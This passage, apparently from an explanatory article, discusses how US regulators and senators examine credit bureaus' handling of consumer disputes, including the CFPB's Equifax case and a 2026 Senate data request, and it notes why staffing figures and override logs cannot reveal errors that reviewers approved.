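In the United States, bank examiners generally keep their requests to individual companies confidential, so enforcement orders are the best public guide to what they ask for. In the Equifax case, the CFPB looked at agents' instructions, the documents agents never opened and Equifax's failure to audit its vendor. After ProPublica's analysis, four senators asked the three credit bureaus to provide data on disputes and complaints and details of their procedures and staffing by May 14, 2026, according to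 the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Duckworth, Kim, Blunt Rochester Press Credit Reporting Companies on Abandoning Consumers*.

Staffing figures and procedures can show that a company lacks the people to investigate properly, but they can't show how many mistakes its reviewers miss. A complete log of overrides can't show this either, because it leaves out every mistake that a reviewer approved.
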